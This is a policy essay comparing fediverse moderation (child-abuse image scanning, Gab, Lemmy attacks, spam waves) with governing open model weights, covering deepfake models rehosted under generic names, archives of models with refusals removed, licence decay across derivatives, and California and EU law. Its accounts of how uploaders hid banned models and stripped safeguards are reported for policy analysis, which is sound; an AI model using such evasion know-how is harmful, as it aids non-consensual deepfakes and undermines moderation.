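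IFTAS's cheaper services survived. It still publishes alerts, guidance and blocklists, including one that staff review by hand and another of abandoned or unmoderated servers. The lists still need upkeep. In July 2026, IFTAS's *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026) told administrators to stop using the broken web service that had supplied its lists and to switch to downloadable files. A list in a file costs little to distribute and keeps working for a while if its maintainer falls ill, whereas scanning stops as soon as the funding ends.

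There is still demand for shared help. Hof reported that 67% of respondents to the 2026 survey wanted tools that would let trusted people from other servers help to moderate, and 60% wanted a shared service to handle defence against bots and spam. Some operators said that being able to step away, knowing someone else would take over, was crucial to avoiding burnout.

It is less clear who should pay. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), a conference session in September, discussed what role public institutions might play. The organisers contrasted the fediverse with the network around Bluesky, which uses a different protocol and still depends on one venture-backed company for critical moderation functions. Public funding might avoid that dependence, but its supporters would have to overcome some suspicion. In the 2025 survey, one respondent called the scanning services "a data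 grab", and another accused IFTAS of building mechanisms for government and corporate control.

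## How do abusers use the gaps, and does the same happen with model weights?

Each instance in a federated network is responsible only for its own members, so people who want to spread abuse can look for an instance that nobody moderates or set up their own. They have done both since at least 2019. Most of their methods have a counterpart in the misuse of model weights, although a copied model is much harder to contain than a copied post.

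### Child-abuse images on the largest Mastodon instances

*Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (Thiel and DiResta, July 2023) reports a search for known child sexual abuse material on Mastodon. We Distribute, a site that covers the fediverse, describes the method in its summary, *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*. The researchers ran two days of public posts from the 25 largest instances they could reach, about 325,000 posts, through PhotoDNA. This Microsoft tool turns a picture into a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The researchers kept no pictures and reported every match to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

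They found 112 matches, or about one in every 2,900 posts, the first within five minutes. Another 554 explicit images appeared alongside hashtags or keywords common among people who exploit children. The twenty most common of these hashtags also appeared on 1,217 text-only posts, mostly about trading material elsewhere or grooming children.

Most of the matches came from one Japanese instance, and the researchers noted that the problem was much more frequent on Instagram and Twitter, so Euronews (2023) overstated it by describing Mastodon as "teeming" with such content. But 112 is an undercount for the posts they examined, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already reported and catalogued.

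The study also found weaknesses in how instances handle such images. Thiel wrote at the time that a second test had found the matching posts on other instances too. The instance where a post originated didn't consistently send deletion requests to the others when it removed the post, so their administrators could be storing an illegal image without knowing it.

Many administrators had already defederated from Japanese instances, because Japan treats computer-generated images of this kind more leniently. Thiel called defederating "a blunt instrument" that "allows the damage to continue". It keeps the images away from members of the blocking instances, but people on the blocked ones can keep trading them with fewer outsiders to object. Thiel thought better tools might make it possible to get the large Japanese instances to remove at least the real photographs, which are also illegal in Japan.

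### Gab moves to Mastodon's software

In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, rebuilt its site on a modified version of Mastodon. Mastodon is free software, so its developers couldn't refuse Gab permission to use it. They could only block Gab on the servers they ran and hope that other operators would do the same. The developer of an open-weight model can do about as much when an unwelcome user downloads it.

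Gab's arrival rapidly spread hate speech to other instances, according to Zia and colleagues. Administrators responded by sharing blocklists, and many cut Gab off. Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, cite this as a notable case of collective action on a network with no central authority. Gab later switched off federation.

Isolation worked against Gab partly because Gab was easy to identify. Its users were all at one notorious address, which administrators of other instances could block without losing anyone they wanted to hear from. Gab kept its software and members but lost its audience on those instances.

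### The Lemmy attacks and the spam wave of 2024

Abusers who hide among ordinary users are harder to isolate. In August 2023 attackers posted child-abuse images on Lemmy.world, the largest instance of Lemmy, a federated discussion forum similar to Reddit. Other instances automatically stored copies, so volunteers who had nothing to do with the attack had illegal images on their own machines. Lemmy.world restricted new accounts and closed the forum the attackers had targeted. Some administrators elsewhere deleted every picture their instance had stored in the previous few days because they had no way to identify the illegal ones. They could also have defederated from Lemmy.world, but that would have cut their members off from the busiest part of the network because of a few accounts.

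In February 2024, spammers exploited Mastodon instances with absent administrators. They used scripts to open accounts on many small instances where anyone could join without approval, then sent spam to people across the network. Nobody closed the accounts on the neglected instances, so administrators elsewhere had to block those instances one by one, which also blocked their honest members.

Mastodon's developers then changed the software so that an instance with open registration switches to manual approval if no moderator has been active for a week. The fix doesn't depend on the owner noticing a problem, but an owner who has lost interest may not install the update.

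### Why small operators miss what large platforms catch

Roth, who had headed trust and safety at Twitter, and Lai compared the published moderation tools of twelve platforms and held group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers. Facebook and YouTube could block known harmful links and match uploaded pictures against databases of illegal ones, but Mastodon could do neither. A Mastodon moderator who found a child-abuse image had to download it, upload it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and keep it for 90 days before deleting it.

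Adding a scanner to every instance would be wasteful because hundreds of them would send the same picture for checking. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* also pointed out that tools such as PhotoDNA were designed for centrally managed services and would need to be adapted for federated ones.

Even with better tools, a small operator would see less than a large company does. A company that runs a whole network can search all its accounts for groups that behave alike, but a Mastodon administrator has complete logs only for local members. Roth and Lai's interviewees pointed out that someone who spreads fake accounts across several of the biggest instances may look unremarkable on each one, and no single administrator sees the full operation. Defederation doesn't help in this case, because few administrators would cut off the biggest instances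 to remove a handful of accounts.

Reports have the same limits, because a member's complaint generally goes to the moderators of an instance, who have no built-in way to warn the rest of the network. Moderators have tried posting warnings under a common hashtag, but they told Roth and Lai that it was hard to act on an accusation without first-hand confirmation. Meta, Google and Twitter, by contrast, used to exchange details of manipulation campaigns regularly. They can't practically do that with thousands of volunteers, and they have no reliable way to tell a real administrator from an impostor who wants to find out what they know.

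Most of the developers and administrators agreed that moderation needs some central body, but not on what it should look like. If a shared record explains why an account is listed, other moderators can check the reasoning, but the offender can also read it and learn what to change. This problem may have no good solution.

The evidence on federated networks therefore points to four gaps: some instances are unattended, abusers can move to a more tolerant host, reports and removals on one instance don't carry over to others, and there is no shared record of offenders. Model weights have the same four gaps, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

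### From Civitai to Hugging Face

The best-documented move between sites followed Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025. Civitai blamed new laws in the United States and Europe as well as its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It gave uploaders a short time before removing their models, and by the time it did, some users had begun to organise an archive on Discord. The channel had hundreds of members in July, and they had a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches.

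404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, many under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Nobody could find them by searching the site for a celebrity, and nothing on their pages showed moderators what the files were for. The archivists had built a separate website where visitors could look up a deleted model by its old name, its old address or its hash (a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, which is the same for every exact copy). That website then linked to the new copy on Hugging Face.

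The reporter found the models by using the archivists' own index and a spreadsheet of what Civitai had deleted, including names and hashes, that University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic had. Hugging Face could have done the same with a list from Civitai. But a match wouldn't necessarily have shown that a model broke Hugging Face's rules, which banned sexual content made without consent but didn't explicitly ban models of real people. A model could therefore break Civitai's new rules and comply with Hugging Face's. Carol's posts raised the same difficulty, because they were allowed on instance Y but unwelcome on instance X.

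Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and roughly a tenth of them had reappeared on Hugging Face by July. The ban may have made most of them harder to get, but the archivists were still uploading and had probably saved the most popular models first. The count also leaves out private copies and doesn't show whether people made fewer deepfakes because of the ban.

Transformer reported that just a few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection of celebrity pornography models, so a shared record of offenders would have been short. It also reported that one of these accounts mentioned its connection to the archive in its profile.

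### Copies made in case of a ban

Some groups prepare for takedowns before a hub bans anything. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". The site relies on file sharing, where people send pieces of a file directly to each other, so there is no central store for a court or company to close. "Never" is an exaggeration, because a shared file disappears once the last person who has it goes offline, but deleting the original from Hugging Face would not affect the other copies.

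*LibreAGI* (2026), an article on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only site that tries to prevent the last copy of a model from being lost. People join by invitation or application and earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy exists. On 30 November 2026, the public catalogue listed 33 models, 23 of them with their refusals removed. Every original was still on Hugging Face the next day, with no conditions on access. For now, the site is insurance against a ban, and its catalogue is far smaller than Hugging Face's.

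Licence labels can also change when files move. The catalogue listed four compressed models under the permissive Apache licence, although their original pages stated that the parent model's terms applied. The files matched the originals exactly, so a hash would still have identified them.

Far more copying happens in the open. ThreatDown, a security company, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labelled as free of guardrails. These models had 22 million downloads within 30 days. New uploads rose from 75 in July 2025 to a peak of 822 in April 2026. ThreatDown sells security products and so benefits when businesses are worried, but its model count is close to the 6,500 that Stokel-Walker reported for July. The download figure includes repeated and automated requests, but even if only one in a hundred left a lasting copy on a new machine, that would be 220,000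 copies in a month, and Hugging Face could not recall any of them.

Someone who copies a model can easily relabel it too. Hugging Face removed only the copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking, which gave other uploaders a reason to choose discreet names.

### A removal that didn't travel

In late November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face for hidden malicious programs. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the scan found five models containing them, two of which were advertised as "uncensored". Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, which runs a popular public library of models for home use.

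The people at risk here were those who downloaded the models, not people harmed by someone else's use of them. But the removal didn't reach a second site, much like the deletions Thiel observed on Mastodon. Federated networks have a standard message for requesting that other instances delete a post, but their software doesn't always send it, and model hubs have no common equivalent.

It is encouraging that one researcher scanned the entire public catalogue and then released the scanner for anyone to use. The scan worked because the malicious code was in the files, so a similar scan wouldn't find a model's harmful abilities.

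### Unattended applications

A Space, a browser application on Hugging Face, is the closest thing to an unattended instance. Its author may publish a photo editor and forget about it while strangers keep using it. Bouchaud and Semenzin found that very few image and video Spaces check their output.

In August 2026 their organisation, AI Forensics, followed up with a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce intimate images without the subject's consent. The prototype weakens Hugging Face's argument that it can't police the whole platform. Testing what an application can do doesn't filter individual requests, but it would show the company which applications most need a filter.

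Hugging Face can also switch off a Space that runs on its machines when the author is absent. Mastodon's developers had no equivalent power during the spam wave.

### Do uploaders need a lenient country?

Some hosts on federated networks are beyond the easy reach of other countries' regulators. Besides the Japanese instances, Tech Policy Press' *Online Safety and the Great Decentralization* cites pravda.me, a Mastodon instance in Saint Petersburg with more than 17,000 active users in 2023, as an early sign of inauthentic behaviour. Its location alone proves little about who ran the accounts, but an American or European regulator could hardly have closed it.

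Model weights didn't have to move to another country in the recorded cases. Civitai, Hugging Face and the company that sells access to GLM-5.3 without refusals are all based in the United States. When Transformer wrote about the relocated deepfake models in July 2025, neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual images without consent, although sharing the images themselves was illegal in both. Uploaders have so far exploited differences between companies' rules more than differences between countries' laws, and there is little evidence of banned models moving to lenient countries in large numbers. That could change as laws tighten, since a hub that loses a market or faces a fine has a stronger reason to remove models than one that receives a complaint.

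### A post and a file

A model hub partly resembles an instance in a federated network, in that it sets its own rules and can't enforce them anywhere else. Delisting a model resembles defederation. But Gorwa and Veale (2023) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that AI systems are among the hardest things platforms have had to govern, because they can contain content and also serve as open-ended tools. A model is harder for a moderator to judge than a post because it may be able to produce a million different pictures, most of them harmless.

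| Federated network | Open weights | Where the likeness breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| An instance carries posts | A hub distributes models | The instance delivers a post every time a member views it; the hub delivers a file once |
| An instance carries posts | An inference host runs models | The host handles every request, but customers can leave and run the same weights elsewhere |
| Defederation | Delisting | Defederation protects the members of the instance that blocks; delisting mostly protects strangers |
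| A blocklist of addresses | A list of file hashes | An instance that changes its address loses its connections; any small edit gives a file a new hash |

The most important difference is how the material is delivered. Alice, on instance X, reads Carol's posts through X, even if they arrived months ago. If X's administrator blocks Carol late, the block is still useful because Alice won't see Carol's posts the next time she opens her timeline. By contrast, hub D's involvement with F ended when F finished downloading the medical model, so removing the model a month later stops only new downloads.

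This is also why isolation works much better on people than on models. Gab wanted an audience, and other administrators could take most of it away. A model with its refusals removed works just as well on an offline computer.

Thousands of volunteers defederate because it spares their own members spam and harassment. But a person who downloads a deepfake model wants it, and the woman whose face it reproduces may never have heard of the hub, so the hub's users are unlikely to demand the model's removal. This helps explain why the pressure has had to come from payment companies, journalists and regulators. A closer parallel on federated networks is the trade in child-abuse images on instances that others have blocked. Defederation spares people who would otherwise see the images, but it does not make the children in them any safer.

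Open weights are easier to deal with in one respect, because a few hubs handle most of the distribution, whereas Mastodon has thousands of instances. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a small number of models, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x, produce a disproportionate share of sexual AI videos online, and that people get variants of these models largely from a few sites such as Civitai. Someone determined will find a copy elsewhere, but many people will use only what a quick search turns up. A handful of companies can also agree on a common rule far more easily than the thousands of volunteers who run Mastodon instances.

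### Which lessons carry over?

A shared record of removed models looks like the most useful idea to borrow. Hubs could exchange hashes of files they have removed for serious harm, along with the accounts that uploaded them. The reporter's success with the Civitai models suggests that generic names would then do little to hide exact copies. The record would miss copies that somebody had compressed or trained a little further, and the tools for tracing a model's ancestry aren't yet reliable enough to catch those.

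The shared list would also need safeguards that blocklists on federated networks often lack, such as a stated reason for each entry and a way to appeal. Each hub should decide for itself how to handle a match, since the models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face included two of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might well want for satire. One of Roth and Lai's interviewees also warned that bad actors could use shared lists to silence marginalised groups. The list shouldn't be public, because it would help people find the models. The table of hashes on the Civitai archivists' website already works well for that purpose.

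When a hub takes down a dangerous model, it should also share the removal notice, for example with other hubs, the large inference hosts and the original developer. Inference hosts are the most important recipients because they are in the same position as Alice's instance. They handle each request as it comes, so even a late warning lets them prevent further use on their service.

Hugging Face could adapt Mastodon's automatic switch to manual approval for Spaces. If nobody answers a serious complaint about a photo editor within a few days, Hugging Face could suspend the application until someone does. No such default can work for a downloaded file, because Hugging Face can't disable a copy on someone else's computer.

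Moderating model weights mainly requires different timing from moderating Pleroma instances. Pleroma administrators often blocked other instances late, but the blocks still did some good. The malicious models on Hugging Face were only about a week old when Faisal reported a total of 2,807 downloads. For weights, an hour of checking before a model is listed does more good than a month of removals afterwards. Hubs can't check every upload that closely, but they could hold back new versions of the few most capable model families, and uploads from accounts with earlier violations, until someone has reviewed them. Honest uploaders would have to wait, and some would object to giving a company that much say over what counts as an open model, but a short delay for a small class of models seems justified.

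These checks cost money, and IFTAS ended its image scanning for lack of funds. A shared team like the one IFTAS ran could test popular uploads for several hubs. Hugging Face, at least, should be able to afford the checks, since Nvidia owns it.

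## Can licences and host duties bind people further down the chain?

Nobody can recall a saved copy of a model, so any remaining control has to come from an obligation on the person who holds it. Developers try to create one through a licence, which sets the terms for copying and using the model. A legislature can also impose duties directly on people further down the chain, or make developers and hubs responsible for enforcing them. California has tried all of these for one narrow duty, labelling AI-generated pictures, video and sound.

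### How a licence passes duties on

A model licence usually relies on copyright. Copyright owners can forbid others to copy their work, so they can attach conditions when they permit it. Restricted model licences list forbidden uses and require anyone who publishes a derivative model to repeat the restrictions in its licence. If a user breaks the terms, the permission can end, and further copying infringes copyright.

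The makers of the language model BLOOM used a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). RAIL licences let people use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful applications, and derivatives generally inherit the restrictions, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). Meta wrote its own licences for its Llama models. The Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, forbid spam, impersonation and fake reviews. They also forbid users to omit any known dangers of their AI system when they describe it to end users, so Meta tried to pass on a safety duty as well as bans. Under the Llama 3 licence, Meta can terminate a user's permission for any breach, and the user must then delete every copy, according to ConductAtlas. The licence doesn't specify whether the user first gets a chance to fix the breach.

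Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the model, provided that they include the licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices. These licences don't restrict what the model is used for, so derivatives inherit no such restrictions, and a developer can't withdraw permission from someone whose use they object to.

Many leading open-weight developers now choose permissive licences, including for recent Qwen text models, Mistral Small, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V4 (tianpan.co, 2026). Even Meta released its new open model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 in September 2026, which Willison (2026) welcomed as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". The change helps people who build on the model, but the licence no longer passes on any safety duty.

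Restricted licences may also be hard to enforce, because it isn't clear that copyright protects model weights, which are numbers adjusted by a training algorithm. If it doesn't, the developer may have only a contract claim against people who accepted its terms. F, at the end of the hypothetical chain, may never have seen A's terms, let alone accepted them.

### What happens to the terms when people reuse a model?

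In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether licence terms reach the software built on models. They searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, then analysed the code to check that each program loaded the model. This left 136,375 software projects. They scanned the projects' licence files and compared them with the models' licences, using a table of which licences are compatible.

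In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, the two licences conflicted. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had a restricted licence of the RAIL or Llama type and the project had a permissive one. Projects kept a restricted licence only 0.4% of the time. Most of the conflicts look like carelessness, since in 86.4% of them the project could have chosen a licence that satisfied the model's terms.

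The 35.5% probably overstates the number of actual breaches. A program can have an MIT licence for its own code and download a Llama model under Meta's terms when somebody runs it, in which case the program's author hasn't passed on any weights. The result also depends heavily on which compatibility table is used. Checking the same links against a table from the European Commission's licensing tool flagged only 3.2% of them, because that table has no rules for model licences. Neither problem affects the 0.4% figure, though, and someone who installs one of these programs will hardly ever find the model's restrictions among its licence files.

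People neglect the small duties in permissive licences too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models that had both, 5.75% kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications had complete licence paperwork for their own code. Software developers evidently can include a licence file when it is customary, so the failure seems to come from habits on Hugging Face, where uploaders often only pick a licence label from a list.

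An application builder who uses an inference host may never see a licence file. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, which used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI. Kimi's modified MIT licence requires large commercial users to credit the model. It was never publicly settled whether Cursor met that condition, and the companies appear to have resolved the matter between themselves. Cursor's million users couldn't see which model was writing their code.

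### The "governance horizon"

Restrictions also become less common as people build models from other models. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a derivative. They then used a program to search each model's licence text for restrictions on harmful use. They tested the program on 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified. It was right 96% of the time when it reported a restriction, and it found 91% of the actual restrictions.

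The team traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models that had such restrictions. The share that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, so it fell by roughly four fifths over three steps. The pattern was broadly similar in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues then asked how often an outsider could tell from public information whether restrictions applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because, from there on, there is too little public evidence to decide for at least 80% of models.

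The 38% matters more than the horizon, because few models are that many steps from an original. After a single step, an outsider usually can't tell what terms apply. Leaving the restrictions out of a model card doesn't end their legal force, as Xu and colleagues point out, so a user may still owe a duty that they have no practical way of discovering.

Merged models were slightly more likely to lose licence restrictions when only some of their parents had them. These models came out under a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions.

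Ordinary software doesn't show the same collapse. Xu and colleagues followed Python packages that depend on others with a strict open-source licence, and scored each licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ, but the proposed explanation is convincing. A package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, and each dependency keeps its own licence. A fine-tuned model absorbs its parent's weights into a new file, and the parent's terms disappear unless the fine-tuner restates them.

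The hub could require derivatives to carry their parents' licence restrictions. Xu and colleagues first simulated Hugging Face automatically copying a parent's restrictions to derivatives without a usable licence label. The horizon did not move until the rule covered more than half of these models, because many belonged to families in which no ancestor had a usable label either. Requiring uploaders to declare a licence for every model worked better. The horizon moved to 8.5 steps on average when this rule was applied to half of the unlabelled models, and to 19.8 when it was applied to three quarters. However, the simulation treats a model as settled once it has a label, and it labelled models without any informative ancestor "restrictive" by default, whereas real uploaders would probably choose any label that let them complete the form.

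### An attempt at enforcement

Developers have rarely tried to enforce these licences. In 2026 Meta sent a legal notice about Llama derivatives to the Heretic Free Software Project, a small open-source group. The project removed the derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* noted that Meta's specific legal claims were not fully public.

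The notice worked without a court ruling, presumably because a small volunteer project did not want to fight a lawsuit against Meta. We therefore don't know whether a court would have upheld the licence. The notice also affected only the copies controlled by a named, cooperative group. Restricted licences may therefore be most useful as grounds for asking a hub or a known publisher to take something down.

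### California tries to carry one duty down the chain

California's AI Transparency Act requires a company whose system generates pictures, video or sound to put a hidden label in them that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Text is exempt. The Act does not regulate whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model with its refusals removed can still comply. A separate California law covers incident reports from frontier developers. But the AI Transparency Act is a good test of whether a legal duty can follow a model as it passes from one party to another, because legislators have now written the relevant rules in two different ways.

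California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered only providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers had to require licensees by contract to keep the system's labelling function, and had to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled it.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added a duty for hubs. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers source code or model weights for download to Californians may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required labels. This duty has no size threshold.

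The revocation rule lasted less than two months. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) described it to clients in August, and on 30 September California enacted another amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. In May, according to a California Legislature analysis, the bill would have cut the time for revoking a licence to 48 hours. A later draft gave providers 72 hours to terminate the permission of any identifiable licensee who had broken the rules. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), keeps the 72 hours but lets the provider send a notice instead of terminating the permission.

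| | 2024 rule | SB 1000, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a provider | Anyone whose system has over a million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California | Anyone who produces a system that is publicly accessible in California |
| When licensing the system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the labelling function | Tell the licensee about their duties under the Act |
| On learning that a licensee has broken the rules by modifying the system | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, either terminate the permission or notify the licensee, if identifiable |
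| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and offering it, and report back |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | The state, a county or a city can seek a court order | The provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General |

SB 1000 also states that providers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that they must still act on what they know. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider.

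### Can anyone revoke an open-source licence?

In June, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs had asked legislators to drop the compulsory revocation rule. They argued that people can safely build on each other's work because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that a developer who had used such a licence would be unable to obey the law. The coalition also considered revocation unnecessary, because the Act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system. It preferred the approach of the EU's code of practice on transparency, under which open-source developers need only describe good practice in their documentation.

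Bradley Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called this argument sophistry. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that promotes free software, he objected first that the AI systems in wide use aren't free software, because companies run them as services on secret code. He added that GitHub hadn't named one open-source system that the law would obstruct.

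He also disputed the coalition's account of the licences. MIT and similar licences let a redistributor add terms, so a company could release a model under MIT with an extra condition that satisfied California. The GPL, a stricter licence that requires people to share modified versions on the same terms, ends automatically when somebody violates it. Anyone who can't satisfy both the GPL and another legal obligation must also stop distributing the software.

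Kühn is right that "irrevocable" licences can have conditions and can end when somebody breaks them, but the GPL ends when a user breaks its terms, and disabling a label doesn't break them. Adding a condition, as he suggests, would work for new releases but not for weights already released without it, and the result would no longer be the plain MIT licence that users know and trust. His first objection is weaker still. It fits chatbots that run as services, but the Act covers pictures, and Black Forest Labs publishes image models that anyone can download. Such a model may have a licence that its developer can't revoke, even if its secret training data keep it from counting as free software.

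The coalition got most of what it wanted in the final text. A developer who can't revoke a licence can send a notice, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to fix the system or stop using it. This seems a better design than the original because the duty doesn't depend on whether copyright protects weights, whether the licence allows termination, or whether anyone copied the terms from one model card to the next.

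*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026), written shortly before SB 1000 became law, argued that a party's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls. The notice rule fits that principle, but it gives developers the same incentive that hubs already have to avoid looking for problems.

### What "technically feasible" leaves open

The Act no longer has a million-user threshold, so it now covers people as well as companies. A hobbyist who publishes an image model that Californians can download seems to have the same duties as a large company, including providing a free tool for checking labels. SB 1000 eases that requirement by letting providers direct users to someone else's tool.

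The label itself is more of a problem. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but Tse and colleagues concluded that labels on AI content aren't enforceable for open weights, since people can run a model without the labelling software or modify the weights to remove a built-in mark. The Act requires labels only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A court could read this as excusing open-weight developers from most of the requirement, or as requiring the best label currently possible. Under the second reading, people who never tamper with a model would at least produce labelled pictures.

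The uncertainty also affects hubs, whose duty SB 1000 left unchanged. A hub may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the labels the Act requires, and that now includes systems from small providers. If a label isn't feasible for an open-weight model, the hub presumably doesn't breach its duty by listing it, but its lawyers may not want to rely on that reading. Hugging Face could ask uploaders of image, video and audio models to state whether their model adds a label. The answers would help honest users, but they would also give the company the knowledge that triggers its duty.

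### The Act applied to the chain from A to F

The language model in the original chain answers medical questions in text, so the Act requires no labels from anyone in the chain. Suppose instead that A's model generates pictures and adds a hidden label to each one. A publishes the model under Apache 2.0 with a note about the Act. B fine-tunes it for medical illustrations and keeps the label. C compresses B's version, which disables the label.

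A must label its pictures and offer a checking tool. B probably has the same duties, because it has probably produced a system of its own. C may not have them, because it is debatable whether compressing a model counts as "producing" a system. But C is also a licensee, since under Apache 2.0 everyone who receives the weights gets permission directly from A.

If a journalist tells A what C has done, A has 72 hours to act. It can't revoke an Apache licence, so it sends C a notice through hub D's messaging system. C then has 96 hours to restore the label or withdraw the file, and to tell A which it has done. This deadline falls at most seven days after A's discovery. If C misses it, the case goes to the Attorney General, who may have little success if C is an anonymous account in another country.

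From January 2027, D, the hub, must remove C's file once it knows that the required label is missing. But the Act doesn't oblige A to tell D. A has to notify C and perhaps the Attorney General, so D may hear nothing, even though only D could stop further downloads within minutes. Legislators could close this gap by requiring A to send D a copy of its notice.

Inference host E is still serving C's version to customers. The notice procedure applies to a licensee who *modified* the system, and E only runs it. E might count as a provider in its own right, but it isn't clear that it has created or produced anything. This gap is unfortunate because E could label every picture it delivers, whatever C did to the file.

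F can keep making unlabelled pictures at home with the copy already on the machine. F also didn't modify the model, so A would have no notice to send even if it knew who F was.

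## When does a fine-tuner become the responsible provider under EU law?

California's notice rule covers anyone who breaks the labelling rules by modifying a system, however small the change. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases duties first on the role a person or company plays. A fine-tuner usually has no duties for the model itself unless the change takes a very large amount of computing power. Since 2 December 2026, however, a fine-tuner who makes a tool for undressing people in photos has risked a heavy fine, even if the training took only fifteen minutes.

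### Models, systems and the people behind them

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a working product built on a model, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. Whoever develops a general-purpose model and first supplies it in the EU under their own name is its *provider*, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and it can generate language, or pictures or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about 10²³ FLOP.

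| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer A | Documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A, if its model were among the most advanced | All of the above, plus risk assessment and reduction, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reports |
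| Provider of a system | A company that sells a chatbot built on A's model | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark generated content; far stricter rules for high-risk uses |
| Deployer | A clinic that uses the chatbot | Disclose deepfakes; follow the instructions and supervise the system if it is high-risk |

None of the duties in the first row requires A to make its model refuse anything. Hub D isn't the provider of the models on its site, because the Commission assigns that role to the developer who uploads them. F, who uses the model at home, isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Hobbyist C may fall outside the rules too, because a model counts as being on the market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

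### What does the open-source exemption remove?

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare either set of documentation or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because published weights reveal little about either.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, requires very large companies to get separate permission. But the European Commission does allow some safety conditions. Developers can impose proportionate bans on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, and they can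 verify users before a download.

Lawmakers justified the exemption partly by arguing that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to provide. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights does nothing to reduce the danger it poses. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add others because of their capabilities or reach.

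A provider whose model will exceed that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, but it can't avoid the classification by citing the model's safeguards. This rule is especially sensible for open weights, because other people can remove the safeguards.

### One third of the original training compute

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission considers them one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines use compute as an indicator of such a change, so a modifier becomes a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

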